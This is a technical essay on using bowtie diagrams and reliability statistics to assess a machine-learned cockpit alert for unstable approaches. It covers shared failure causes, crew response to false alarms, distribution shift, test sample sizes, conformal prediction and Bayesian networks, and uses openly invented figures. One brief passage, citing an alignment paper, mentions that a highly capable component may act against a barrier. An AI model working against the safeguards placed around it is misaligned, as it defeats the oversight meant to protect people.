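The airline's team already knows that the alert and the callout rely on the same pilot to fly the go-around, and perhaps on the same airspeed sensor. It also needs to compare failure rates. In a simulator, it can continue the approaches where the alert didn't lead to a correction and measure how often the callout fails on them. Slow changes in speed, for example, may be hard for both the model and the monitoring pilot to notice. If the callout fails on more than half of these approaches, multiplying the average failure rates underestimates the frequency of the top event.

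A learned component can also be least reliable when another component has failed. Adelard notes that unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that are rare in the training data, such as those that arise when a neighbouring component fails. For example, a faulty airspeed sensor would mislead the pilots and also give the model a kind of input that was rare in training.

A common remedy is to add a second component developed separately by a different team. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that this improves reliability overall. But they warn that engineers cannot simply assume the two components fail independently, and that the benefit in any particular system is very hard to quantify.

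*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* gives an example of barriers that are drawn separately but share a weakness. Its bowtie for a dam's spillway gate includes intrusion detection, plausibility checks on sensor data, and operator alarms. An attacker with access to the control network could use that access to defeat all three. The attacker could also change the water-level readings gradually, keeping them within the plausible range while the reservoir moved towards an unsafe level. Because the paper analyses a representative plant, it shows that the barriers could fail together but not how often they would.

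The paper also claims that nothing in the traditional process requires a team to look for such dependencies. That is too strong, since the CCPS and Energy Institute handbook makes independence a condition for every barrier. But the paper's practical advice to keep the bowtie and add a check for shared networks, authentication and software is sound. For the airline's alert, the check should also cover shared training data.

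*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which all safeguards have the same failure modes, so adding more safeguards gives no extra protection. A highly capable component may act against a barrier, in which case the barrier's failure is not independent of the component.

### Feedback between the alert and its users

A bowtie reads from left to right, so it cannot show an effect that loops back to its cause. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) illustrates such a loop with an imaginary AI system that recommends runway schedules in air traffic control. The human can accept a recommendation or use their own plan. After repeated failures, they may start to ignore the system without trying to understand it, so its good recommendations also go unused.

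People can also trust a system too much. Adelard warns that those who have had good results from one may keep relying on it after changes in its surroundings have made it less accurate.

The airline's bowtie already includes crews who are tired of false alarms, but other feedback loops are easier to miss. A monitoring pilot who trusts the alert may watch the instruments less closely, so improving the alert could make callouts worse. Each unnecessary go-around puts an aircraft back in the queue for the runway, and busier controllers may clear more descents late, which is one of the threats on the diagram. The airline can compare callouts and go-arounds from before and after it installed the alert, though a new route or a change in pilot training could also explain any difference.

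Retraining can create another feedback loop. Suppose engineers retrain the model on flights that had the alert in service. Some approaches that were heading for instability will look stable in the new data because the crew corrected them in time. If the engineers label those approaches as good, the model may learn not to alert on similar approaches.

A team can write each of these effects as an escalation factor, but that captures only one step of the loop, not how the effect builds up over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this as a difference between bowtie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts treat interactions between components as possible causes of harm. The alert is likely to fail the feedback test because it works by changing what people do.

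### Stability and the reasons for failure

An unchanged model can start making more errors, partly because of how engineers trained it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. The overall error rate therefore rises when the rare cases become more common. This often happens when a hospital uses a medical imaging system that developers trained at a university hospital with a different mix of patients.

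The same could happen to the airline. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 approaches heading for instability involve a strong tailwind, and the alert detects 45% of those and 95% of the other 3,600. These invented figures give the overall detection rate of 90%. If the weather changes so that 1,000 of the 4,000 involve a strong tailwind, the same model detects only 82.5%, and the number it misses rises from 400 to 700.

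Adelard concludes that a description of the operating environment must include both the range of possible inputs and how often each kind occurs. For the airline, this means recording the share of approaches with a strong tailwind and comparing detection rates separately for each wind condition, runway and season. The airline has to repeat the comparison after every update, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault being fixed.

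Even a good result covers only the conditions the airline thought to compare. The National Academies make a similar point about novelty detectors, which warn when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers test a detector on unfamiliar examples they have collected, but before deployment they cannot check whether those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs it will receive in use.

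The last assumption matters because analysts writing an escalation factor have to explain how and why a barrier fails. Adelard regards a learned component's failures as systematic in principle. But engineers cannot describe precisely which inputs cause them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. It adds that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a particular output.

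Sometimes the real reason is hard to guess. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background of the pictures. They suggest altering details that should not matter and checking whether the answer changes. Similarly, the airline's engineers could take each approach that the alert missed in a strong tailwind and recreate it in a simulator with the same excessive descent rate but no tailwind. If the alert now sounds, they have evidence that the tailwind caused the miss.

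Some misses may remain unexplained after all these changes. The airline can still count them in the barrier's failure rate, but the team cannot draw a specific safeguard against an unknown cause.

### The SafeTeam workshop

The SafeTeam Consortium reached a harsher conclusion about the bowtie than these tests suggest. The CAA hosted a workshop at its Gatwick offices on 16 and 17 September 2024, with some people joining online. There, 21 consortium members examined whether bowties suit highly autonomous aviation systems. The project's use cases included predicting unstable approaches and supporting air traffic controllers.

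The first day covered the elements of a bowtie, an aviation example and an exercise in drawing one. The agenda then set aside 90 minutes for applying the method to AI use cases. Participants thought that bowties illustrated linear cause and effect well but were limited in capturing the "dynamic, probabilistic, and emergent" properties of AI. On the second day they turned to human factors and found that human-machine interactions added complexity that the traditional bowtie was poorly suited to handle.

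The consortium's June 2025 report accepts that the bowtie can be useful for conventional hazards, but concludes that it is "not an appropriate technique for assessing risks associated with higher levels of automation".

This conclusion deserves attention because the participants came from a project that was building such systems, including one much like the airline's alert. But it is a judgement from a workshop, and the report does not describe anyone applying a bowtie and another method to the same use case and counting the hazards each revealed. According to the report, the use cases were not mature enough for a full risk assessment, so the consortium could not determine which method would deal best with the main gaps.

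The workshop's conclusion is not official policy, despite the CAA's role in the workshop. The CAA's subject-matter experts gave input to the project but had not formally reviewed or endorsed the recommendations, and the report calls it premature to set a regulatory position. The report recommends only that organisations consider alternatives to the traditional bowtie, which is milder than the workshop's conclusion. It does not define "higher levels of automation", so it is unclear whether the conclusion applies to an alert that only advises the crew.

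If linear logic makes the bowtie unsuitable for learned components, the same objection applies to fault trees, because the left half of a bowtie is a simplified fault tree. Yet the report lists fault tree analysis among several complementary assessments, alongside alternatives such as STPA, and suggests using it to trace a learned system's false readings to the design, the data or the interaction with people. A full tree has some advantages, such as showing how one faulty sensor can disable two barriers. But it uses the same one-way logic of cause and effect, and an analyst who draws it still has to find out why the model failed.

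### Human barriers also vary

An experienced bowtie user could object that pilots would fail many of the same tests. Pilots get tired, pick up habits, react differently to similar situations and cannot always explain their mistakes, yet bowties have included them for years. HeliHub (2014) reported that the CAA had released 24 bowtie models for aviation, covering human as well as technical factors.

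In one of its bowties, the UK CAA lists poor monitoring caused by complacency or distraction as an escalation factor. It marks the crew's use of procedures that define monitoring roles "Good", their management of workload and distraction "Poor", and training in monitoring skills "Unassessed". According to the CAA's *How were the bowtie templates created*, such ratings relied heavily on the judgement of subject-matter experts. The CAA evidently did not require a stable, measured failure rate before it included a human barrier in a bowtie.

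Barriers can also share a dependence in systems without machine learning. A bowtie template from the UK CAA (2013) covers crews who mishandle a circling approach, in which they fly visually around the airport to line up with a runway. A controller, a terrain-warning system or the crew's own lookout can detect the danger, but in each case the same crew has to fly the aircraft clear of the ground.

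These examples show that variable performance alone is not a good reason to reject the bowtie. The experts' ratings could still be inaccurate, and the comparison with people leaves out two important differences.

Learned components often come in identical copies. An airline's pilots share training and procedures, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but they differ in experience and attention. A learned alert for excessive descent rates may be the same version on every aircraft. If it misses them at a particular runway, it can miss them on every flight there until someone notices the pattern. Adelard warns that spreading a task across many identical AI systems may bring little benefit if one systematic fault makes them all fail. Training each copy on a slightly different selection of data may help, but the effect is unpredictable and engineers would have to test every version separately.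 Bloomfield and Rushby add that a minor risk can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

The other difference is that a learned component can fail in ways that people do not anticipate. A training captain can list many of the reasons a monitoring pilot might miss a high descent rate, because pilots have seen colleagues become tired, distracted or reluctant to challenge a captain. Adelard explains that a model's output can change irregularly between similar inputs, so good results on two test cases do not guarantee a good result on a case between them. Experts who rate a new model as "Good" therefore have much less experience to draw on than those who rate a pilot.

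People can also compensate for problems that no procedure covers. *Issues in assuring human controls in layers-of-defences strategies* (McLeod, 2016) points out that people are often the reason operations go well despite upsets and variability. A monitoring pilot may notice that the captain sounds confused, which the alert cannot do because it receives only the aircraft's data. If the airline replaced the callout with a second learned alert, it would lose this ability even if the new alert had a lower average failure rate.

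### Faults of the notation and faults of the numbers

Some of these problems come from the diagram, while others come from using one fixed set of numbers with it. To tell them apart, a team can ask whether the bowtie would give the right answer with the correct failure rates for today's conditions. If it would, the fault is in the numbers.

The tailwind example passes this check. The barriers and the paths between them stay the same, and only the detection rate has to change, from 90% to 82.5%. The notation allows the numbers to change, and *ReSonAte* already lets them vary with current conditions. Developers who use it have to choose which conditions to include, because each one can make the model more realistic but also adds probabilities to estimate.

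Correct numbers do not solve the feedback problem, because the diagram has no line showing that false alarms slow later responses. They solve only part of the problem of shared causes. The airline could correct the calculation by using the callout's failure rate on approaches where the alert has already failed, but the diagram would still show two separate barriers without the sensor or pilot that connects them. An unknown top event and an unexplained miss are gaps in the team's knowledge, which a different notation would not fill by itself.

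This distinction also helps in judging the three properties that the SafeTeam workshop named. Numbers that change with conditions can represent much of what is "dynamic" about a learned component. The "probabilistic" objection is weak because quantitative bowties already use probabilities. The "emergent" objection is the most serious because it concerns harm that arises from how parts interact. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the claim that significant failures increasingly come from normal variations that happen to coincide. During one landing approach, the controller might clear the descent a little late, the alert might sound near the end of its permitted time, and the monitoring pilot might be busy with a radio call. Each could be within its normal range, so a team looking for a broken barrier might find nothing to add to the bowtie.

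## Estimating how often a learned barrier fails

When the fault is in the numbers, a team can fix it with better measurements. The airline first needs to find the probability of failure on demand for the alert and the crew's response combined. A test report on the model alone won't provide this figure, because it leaves out the pilots and may average in thousands of approaches that needed no alert.

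### Demands, misses and responses

A demand on this barrier is an approach that would be unstable at the decision height if nobody corrected it. The airline has 4,000 of these a year. The other 96,000 approaches place no demand on the barrier, so they don't count toward its failure rate, however well the model handles them.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the general formula from traditional software reliability. In slightly simplified notation, it is

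$$\text{PFD} = \sum_x P_{op}(x)\, O_F(x)$$

Here $P_{op}(x)$ is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible demand $x$ in use. $O_F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails dangerously on that demand and 0 if it doesn't. When people are part of the barrier, $O_F(x)$ becomes a probability between 0 and 1, since the same crew might act on an alert one day and not the next.

An alert counts as a detection only if it sounds early enough to meet the airline's written rule. *The prophet's rite of passage* gives the medical parallel of a system that correctly predicts a cardiac arrest, but only 20 seconds ahead, so no ambulance could arrive in time.

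The crew's response needs an equally exact scoring rule. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar recordings to check whether pilots followed the instructions of TCAS, a system that tells crews to climb, descend or level off to avoid a collision. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who responded as expected would therefore fall just short of that rate if an analyst checked after 8 seconds. They added a second scoring method that allows for this delay.

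Even so, pilots flew a substantial number of the 1,176 instructions incorrectly, and in the worst cases only about a third of responses were correct. The study did not examine why, so it provides no evidence about false alarms. But its results give the airline a strong reason to measure its crews' responses instead of assuming that they follow every alert.

With the airline's invented figures, the calculation is

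$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{alert} \mid \text{demand}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{alert, demand}) = 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

The probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.28. Because the 80% already refers to true alerts, this multiplication doesn't assume that the model and the crew fail independently. The estimate would be wrong if the airline measured responses on a different kind of approach, such as simulator sessions in which every alert is obvious.

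A failure probability of 0.28 means 1,120 failures a year. The model gives no alert in 400 of them, and in the other 720 the crew don't act on the alert. If crews responded as they do now, a perfect model would raise the success rate only to 0.80. Keeping the present model and persuading crews to act on 95% of true alerts would raise it to 0.855.

Mistakes in labelling the test flights can distort these figures badly, because ordinary approaches outnumber demands by 24 to 1. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, which can be wrong. Suppose the airline's software wrongly labels 1% of the 96,000 ordinary approaches as demands. That adds 960 approaches to the count, and the alert correctly stays silent on about 912 of them. The airline would then record 1,312 misses in 4,960 supposed demands, or 26%, although the true miss rate is still 10%.

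### Why overall accuracy is the wrong figure

The model gives the right output on 3,600 demands and 91,200 ordinary approaches, so its accuracy is 94.8%. An alert that never sounded would have a higher accuracy, 96%, because it would be right on all 96,000 ordinary approaches, even though it would miss every demand.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If half the test flights were demands, the same model at the same threshold would score 92.5%. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that the usual accuracy test assumes the test set represents operational use. Engineers often build test sets for other purposes, such as comparing models, so this assumption can fail even when no one has made a mistake.

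### Choosing the threshold

The figures below are invented. Suppose the airline lowers the threshold so that the model detects 97% of demands instead of 90%. The false alarm rate on the other approaches rises from 5% to 15%, so crews act on fewer of the true alerts.

| | Original threshold | More sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Demands detected | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts a year | 3,600 | 3,880 |
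| False alerts a year | 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 43% | 21% |
| True alerts on which crews act | 80% | 65% |
| Success on demand | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Failures a year | 1,120 | 1,478 |

The model misses 280 fewer demands, but the barrier fails 358 more times. The change helps on this path of the bowtie only if crews act on more than about 74% (0.72 ÷ 0.97) of true alerts at the new setting. The airline would still have to weigh the extra go-arounds, which are a threat on another bowtie.

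The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value. It depends on how common demands are as well as on the model:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of approaches that are demands, $h$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. This has an awkward consequence. If better pilot training halved the number of demands to 2,000 a year, the original threshold would give 1,800 true alerts and 4,900 false ones, so the true share would fall from 43% to 27%. The approaches would be safer, but crews would have less reason to believe the alert.

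### How false alarms affect the response

The fall from 80% to 65% is an assumption, and experiments show that it would be hard to predict. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an experiment in which 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged faulty containers of the product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. The students knew the percentage for their group but could not check individual alarms.

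The students eventually responded to almost all alarms when 70% or 90% of them were true, but to only about 16% when 10% were true. Individual responses varied widely. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to all. An airline with an average response rate of 65% could likewise have many crews who nearly always act and some who almost never do, so that the barrier gives the latter very little protection.

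Those students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had ignored a true alarm or acted on a false one, so ignoring every alarm gave them the best score once most were false. A pilot risks far more by ignoring a true alert than by going around unnecessarily, so the turning point in a cockpit should be below 50%. Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier work by Getty and colleagues, in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when 25% were. The airline's two thresholds, 43% and 21%, lie on either side of that gap.

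Pilots can also check an alert against their instruments, which affects how often they respond. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that participants left far fewer alarms unanswered when they could cross-check them. Workload from other tasks affected this result, and an approach is one of the busiest parts of a flight. The airline should therefore measure responses during realistic approaches that include radio calls and checklists.

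Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, compared, in real use, two AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Both had detected every lesion when tested without a doctor, but the first had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and the second 0.6%. In the study of 3,047 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.3% of patients examined without AI, 43.4% of those examined with the first system and 50.4% of those examined with the second.

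Tested alone, the two models would have appeared equally good at detection, but only the one with fewer false alarms helped the doctors. Chung and colleagues suggest that false alarms distracted the doctors or taught them to ignore the markings. The study did not isolate that cause, and the systems differed in other ways. The first system also produced ten times as many false markings that stayed on the screen for 0.1 to 1 second, long enough to draw a doctor's attention.

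The effect of false alarms on responses varies between settings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital monitoring, covered 48 studies that examined alerts. It classed the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some nurses had deliberately switched alarms off. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether the system was fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. The airline can reasonably expect more false alarms to reduce responses, but it would need a trial at each threshold, with its own crews, to find out by how much.

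### How much a test can establish

If engineers replay 200 recorded demands and the model misses 20, the best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but another 200 demands would probably give a slightly different rate. If each demand is an independent draw from the same operational profile, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%. For the airline's 4,000 demands a year, that is about 250 to 600 misses. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many test demands.

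The estimate for the crew's half of the barrier will often rest on less data, because simulator time is expensive. If crews acted on 40 of 50 true alerts in a simulator, the estimate would be 80%, with an interval from 66% to 90%. The airline has to include both ranges in its calculation when it combines this barrier with the callout.

Very low failure rates are much harder to support. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

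$$(1 - 0.001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

This is the source of the common figure of 3,000 failure-free demands. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a failure is only 22%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends limiting both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. It considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one. To limit these risks to 5% and 20% respectively, the airline would need about 19,500 demands and could allow up to 12 failures.

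Supporting a claim that a barrier fails only once in a million demands would take 3 million failure-free demands, or 750 years of the airline's operations. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite two papers from 1993 for the conclusion that testing alone cannot assure safety-critical software. They recommend leaving safety to a conventional function wherever possible, so that a failure of the AI makes the system less reliable but not dangerous. The airline doesn't need to show such a low failure rate for its alert, because the alert fails 28% of the time and is clearly nowhere near it.

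These sample sizes assume that the demands are independent. Zhao warns that related tests can contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 200 demands come from eight days with 25 approaches each, they may share the same winds and runways. A standard correction for groups of $m$ demands with correlation $\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.125 between approaches on the same day, the 200 demands are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 3% and 22%. Replaying each flight 15 times with slightly different sensor noise would be a useful check of whether small changes affect the output, but it wouldn't solve this problem because the test would still cover only 200 demands.

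### Matching the test to actual use

Engineers looking for weaknesses choose hard cases. These help them find faults but give a poor estimate of how often those faults cause failures, so Zhao separates the two purposes. In the earlier tailwind example, the alert detected 45% of demands in a strong tailwind and 95% of the rest. Suppose the engineers choose 100 demands of each kind and get exactly those rates. The alert misses 55 of the strong-tailwind demands and 5 of the others, or 30% overall.

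In service, only 10% of demands involve a strong tailwind, so the engineers should weight the two results accordingly: 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes this kind of re-weighting, which lets a team test rare conditions heavily without overstating their share of the risk. The same method works for the crew's responses if the airline records them separately for each group.

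The weights are uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the failure probability separately for each group of demands, then combines the results over a range of possible usage profiles. It argues that a single prior belief about usage is rarely defensible when there are few records. If the airline thinks strong tailwinds could account for 5% to 25% of demands, the miss rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 17.5%. Better wind records would narrow that range, but more tests under the same conditions would not.

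Zhao's example of a customer-support chatbot shows how to write the result down. The claim specifies the users, the software version, what counts as one use and how severe a failure must be to count. Under the claim, the system is acceptable only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure probability is below a stated limit. A similar claim for the alert would specify the runways, the model version, the threshold and the rule for a timely response. The airline could then tell which later changes make the claim out of date, and use service data to revise it.

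### What the model's confidence score can add

The model gives every approach a score. A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of instability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in five approaches with that score is heading for instability. Engineers can check calibration by grouping recorded approaches by score and comparing the scores in each group with how often those approaches became unstable. If the scores are too high or too low, they can fit a correction to data not used for training.

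The usual corrections make the threshold easier to set, but they don't improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms because they keep the scores in the same order. If the airline considers a missed demand ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should sound the alert whenever the probability of instability is above 1 in 11. This calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on the crew.

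In principle, engineers could also estimate the misses from calibrated scores by adding up the probabilities for all the approaches on which the alert stayed silent. At the original threshold there are 91,600 of these a year, and 400 of them are demands, so the average probability should be 0.44%. If the scores are 0.2 percentage points too low, the estimate leaves out 183 of the 400 misses, so a model that looks well calibrated on a graph can still be too inaccurate for this purpose.

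A separate statistical model can describe the uncertainty in a learned component's error. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) studies a neural network that uses a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The paper uses Gaussian process regression, which gives a distribution of likely values instead of a single estimate, to describe the uncertainty in the network's error. This method suits components that output a number and fail only when their error exceeds a stated limit.

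The model can also use the score to abstain when an input is doubtful, in which case the cockpit display shows "alert unavailable". If the airline leaves abstentions out of the count, it will overstate how often the alert works. Suppose the model abstains on 300 of the 4,000 demands, of which it would have missed 250 and detected 50. It now detects 3,550 of the remaining 3,700, or 96%, compared with 90% without abstention. But the alert sounds on only 3,550 of all 4,000 demands, or 89%. Abstaining helps only if the crew or another system responds usefully when the alert is unavailable, so the airline has to measure that response as well.

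### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded cases to set a threshold with a known average error rate. Engineers collect demands that the model did not see in training. If they have 200 demands and a target miss rate of 10%, they sort the model's scores for those demands and set the threshold at the 20th lowest. The alert sounds for any score at or above the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the next demand resembles the 200 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 20 in 201, or just under 10%. More generally, for $n$ recorded demands and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the engineers use the score in position

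$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

counting from the lowest. The assumption behind this is called exchangeability: the old and new demands could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities.

For a target of 3%, the engineers would set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. The argument works for any model, but a bad model will need a very low threshold and give many false alarms. The method does not limit the number of false alarms or guarantee that the crew will keep responding to alarms.

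For other tasks, conformal prediction can return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the alert, the set might contain "stable", "heading for instability" or both. The engineers can then use a clear rule: the model abstains when the set contains both.

The 10% could mislead the airline because it is an average over all the sets of 200 demands that the engineers might have collected. With the set they did collect, the true miss rate could easily be from 6% to 14%. To meet a target of 1 in 1,000 on average, the formula requires only 999 recorded demands. If the airline wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target, it needs about 3,000, as in the previous calculation.

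The failure rate is also an average over all kinds of demand, so the alert could miss 55% of demands in strong tailwinds and still meet the overall target. The engineers can set a separate threshold for each wind condition, but each then needs its own recorded demands.

### When new data no longer resemble the old

All three techniques depend on past data, so distribution shift can undermine them together. In the earlier case where strong tailwinds became more common, a conformal threshold set for a 10% miss rate would have missed 17.5%, and no one could have told from the scores that the guarantee no longer held. Calibration can fail in the same way. If demands become about twice as common but otherwise look the same, an approach that used to have a 10% chance of instability now has about an 18% chance, but the model still gives it the same score.

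Zhao describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. An estimate from one kind of question can therefore be badly wrong for another that sounds similar, although the mixes were illustrative and do not show how much real use varies.

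A model may fail to abstain under distribution shift, when abstention should help most, because it may not detect that an input is unfamiliar. According to the National Academies, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can overlook a difference that never mattered in the training data. If every aircraft in the airline's recordings used the same flap setting, the model may have learned to ignore the flaps, and could then treat an approach with a different setting as ordinary. The National Academies add that a detector meant to recognise when a system has left its approved conditions will also make errors if it relies on machine learning.

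This argument concerns how networks learn and doesn't measure how often detectors fail, but the airline can use it to choose a test. The engineers can leave all strong-tailwind approaches out of the calibration data, then check whether the model abstains on them and how many it misses. A good result would apply only to that kind of shift.

If the only change is that tailwinds have become more common, the airline's engineers can re-weight the recorded demands and set a new threshold. But if technicians have fitted a new airspeed sensor, no weighting of the old recordings will show how the model responds to it. The engineers need demands recorded or simulated with the new sensor. Until they have enough, the airline should not rely on the alert in those aircraft.

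## Combining barriers and carrying uncertainty through the diagram

The airline has a failure probability of 0.28 for the alert with the crew's response, but the bowtie needs a combined figure for both prevention barriers. The basic calculation multiplies 0.28 by the callout's average failure probability of 0.5 and by 4,000 demands a year, which gives 560 top events a year. *Analyzing system safety and risks under uncertainty using a bow-tie diagram* (Ferdous, Khan and colleagues, 2013) identifies two weak assumptions in such calculations: that analysts know each probability exactly, and that the events are independent. Both are doubtful here, and wrongly assuming independence can cause the larger error.

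### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even if 0.28 and 0.5 were exactly right, the airline's yearly count of top events would vary around 560 by chance, falling between about 517 and 603 in 19 years out of 20. Analysts call this variation aleatory uncertainty, and testing cannot reduce it.

The airline also doesn't know that 0.28 is right. Its test results are compatible with a miss rate of 6% to 15% and a response rate of 66% to 90%. The calculation gives anywhere from about 310 top events a year, if both rates are at the good end, to about 880, if both are at the bad end. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and more testing does reduce it.

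When an analyst adds up thousands of approaches, chance partly cancels out because lucky days offset unlucky ones, but a wrong estimate does not. If the true response rate is 70% and the airline believes it is 80%, the error affects every approach in the same direction.

A single number per barrier hides this problem, because 0.28 looks the same on the diagram whether it comes from 200 demands or 20,000. Suppose the airline has set a limit of 700 top events a year, another invented figure. An estimate of 560 is safely below that limit if the only uncertainty is chance variation, but not if the range is 310 to 880. The airline should therefore record the range and the number of demands next to each barrier's figure.

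### When one barrier's failure makes the next more likely

All these figures are still based on the callout failing half the time, whatever happened to the alert. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that it fails in 80% of the cases where the model missed the problem, because slow changes are hard for the monitoring pilot to notice too. In the cases where the crew ignored an alert, suppose it fails 90% of the time, because a pilot determined to land ignores colleagues as well.

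| Result of the alert | Demands a year | Callout fails | Top events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the problem | 400 | 80% | 320 |
| The crew ignore the alert | 720 | 90% | 648 |
| The crew correct the approach | 2,880 | 36%, if it were needed | 0 |
| All demands | 4,000 | 50% | 968 |

The total is 4,000 × (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.9) = 968, or 73% more than the independent figure. The callout's average failure rate is still 0.5, because it would fail on only about 36% of the approaches that the alert has corrected. The airline could have measured that 0.5 before it installed the alert, when all 4,000 demands depended on the callout. The alert then handles most of the easy cases and leaves the callout with the hard ones, on which it fails 86% of the time.

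Assuming independence would also overstate the benefit of buying the alert. With the callout alone, the airline would have 2,000 top events a year. The alert would appear to prevent 1,440 of them, but because the failures are dependent, it would prevent 1,032.

The airline can quickly check its assumption of independence because its top event is common and flight data recorders capture it. Assuming independence gives about 47 top events a month, while allowing for dependence gives about 81. One month of flights would usually be enough to tell which is closer, provided the number of demands is about right. Analysts can't do this for a top event that occurs once in a thousand years, so they have to find the dependence by examining what the barriers share.

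That examination is especially important when one learned component guards another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards, but note that many guards also need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving car's emergency brake, for example, also has to recognise other vehicles. They propose putting further guards around the learned guard, ending with conventional ones that engineers can check thoroughly.

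Barriers can also interfere with each other even when each one works. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* analyses the October 2021 outage that made Facebook's services unavailable for about six hours. Engineers could have repaired the faulty configuration remotely, but a security response that made sense on its own had closed remote access, so they had to go to the servers in person. Similarly, a cockpit alert that sounds while the monitoring pilot is speaking could drown out the callout.

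### Converting the bowtie into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network gives these dependences a place on the diagram. It is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows a direct influence. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete combination of states is the product of the matching entries:

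$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n) = \prod_i P(A_i \mid \text{parents of } A_i)$$

*Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2013) combines earlier methods for converting fault trees and event trees into Bayesian networks. Khakzad's thesis, *Dynamic safety analysis using advanced approaches* (listed under Rostami in the university library), contains a version of the paper with the full working.

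The conversion starts with the left half of the bowtie, where each basic cause becomes a node with no incoming arrows and a starting probability. Each logic gate becomes a node whose table reproduces the gate, so an AND node has probability 1 when all its inputs have occurred and 0 otherwise. The top event is the last node in this half.

On the right side of the bowtie, each barrier becomes a node with two states, "works" and "fails". An arrow goes from one barrier to a later one only if the later one's failure probability depends on whether the earlier one worked. The consequences become states of a single node, which also has a "safe" state for when the top event doesn't occur. The analyst joins the two halves at the top event. If the top event changes how likely a barrier is to fail, an arrow goes from the top event to that barrier.

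The same test for arrows applies to the airline's two barriers, although they are on the left of the diagram. The alert node needs three states because a missed problem and an ignored alert affect the callout differently.

| Node | Arrows from | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Approach heading for instability | None | Yes 4%, no 96% |
| Alert | Approach | If yes: corrected 72%, missed 10%, ignored 18% |
| Callout | Alert | Fails 36% after a correction, 80% after a miss, 90% after an ignored alert |
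| Top event | Approach, alert, callout | Occurs if the approach is heading for instability, the alert did not lead to a correction and the callout fails |

For each approach heading for instability, the network gives a top-event probability of 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.242. Multiplying by 4,000 gives 968 again. The late go-around on the right-hand side would probably need an arrow from the alert too, because a pilot who has ignored one warning may also refuse to abandon the landing.

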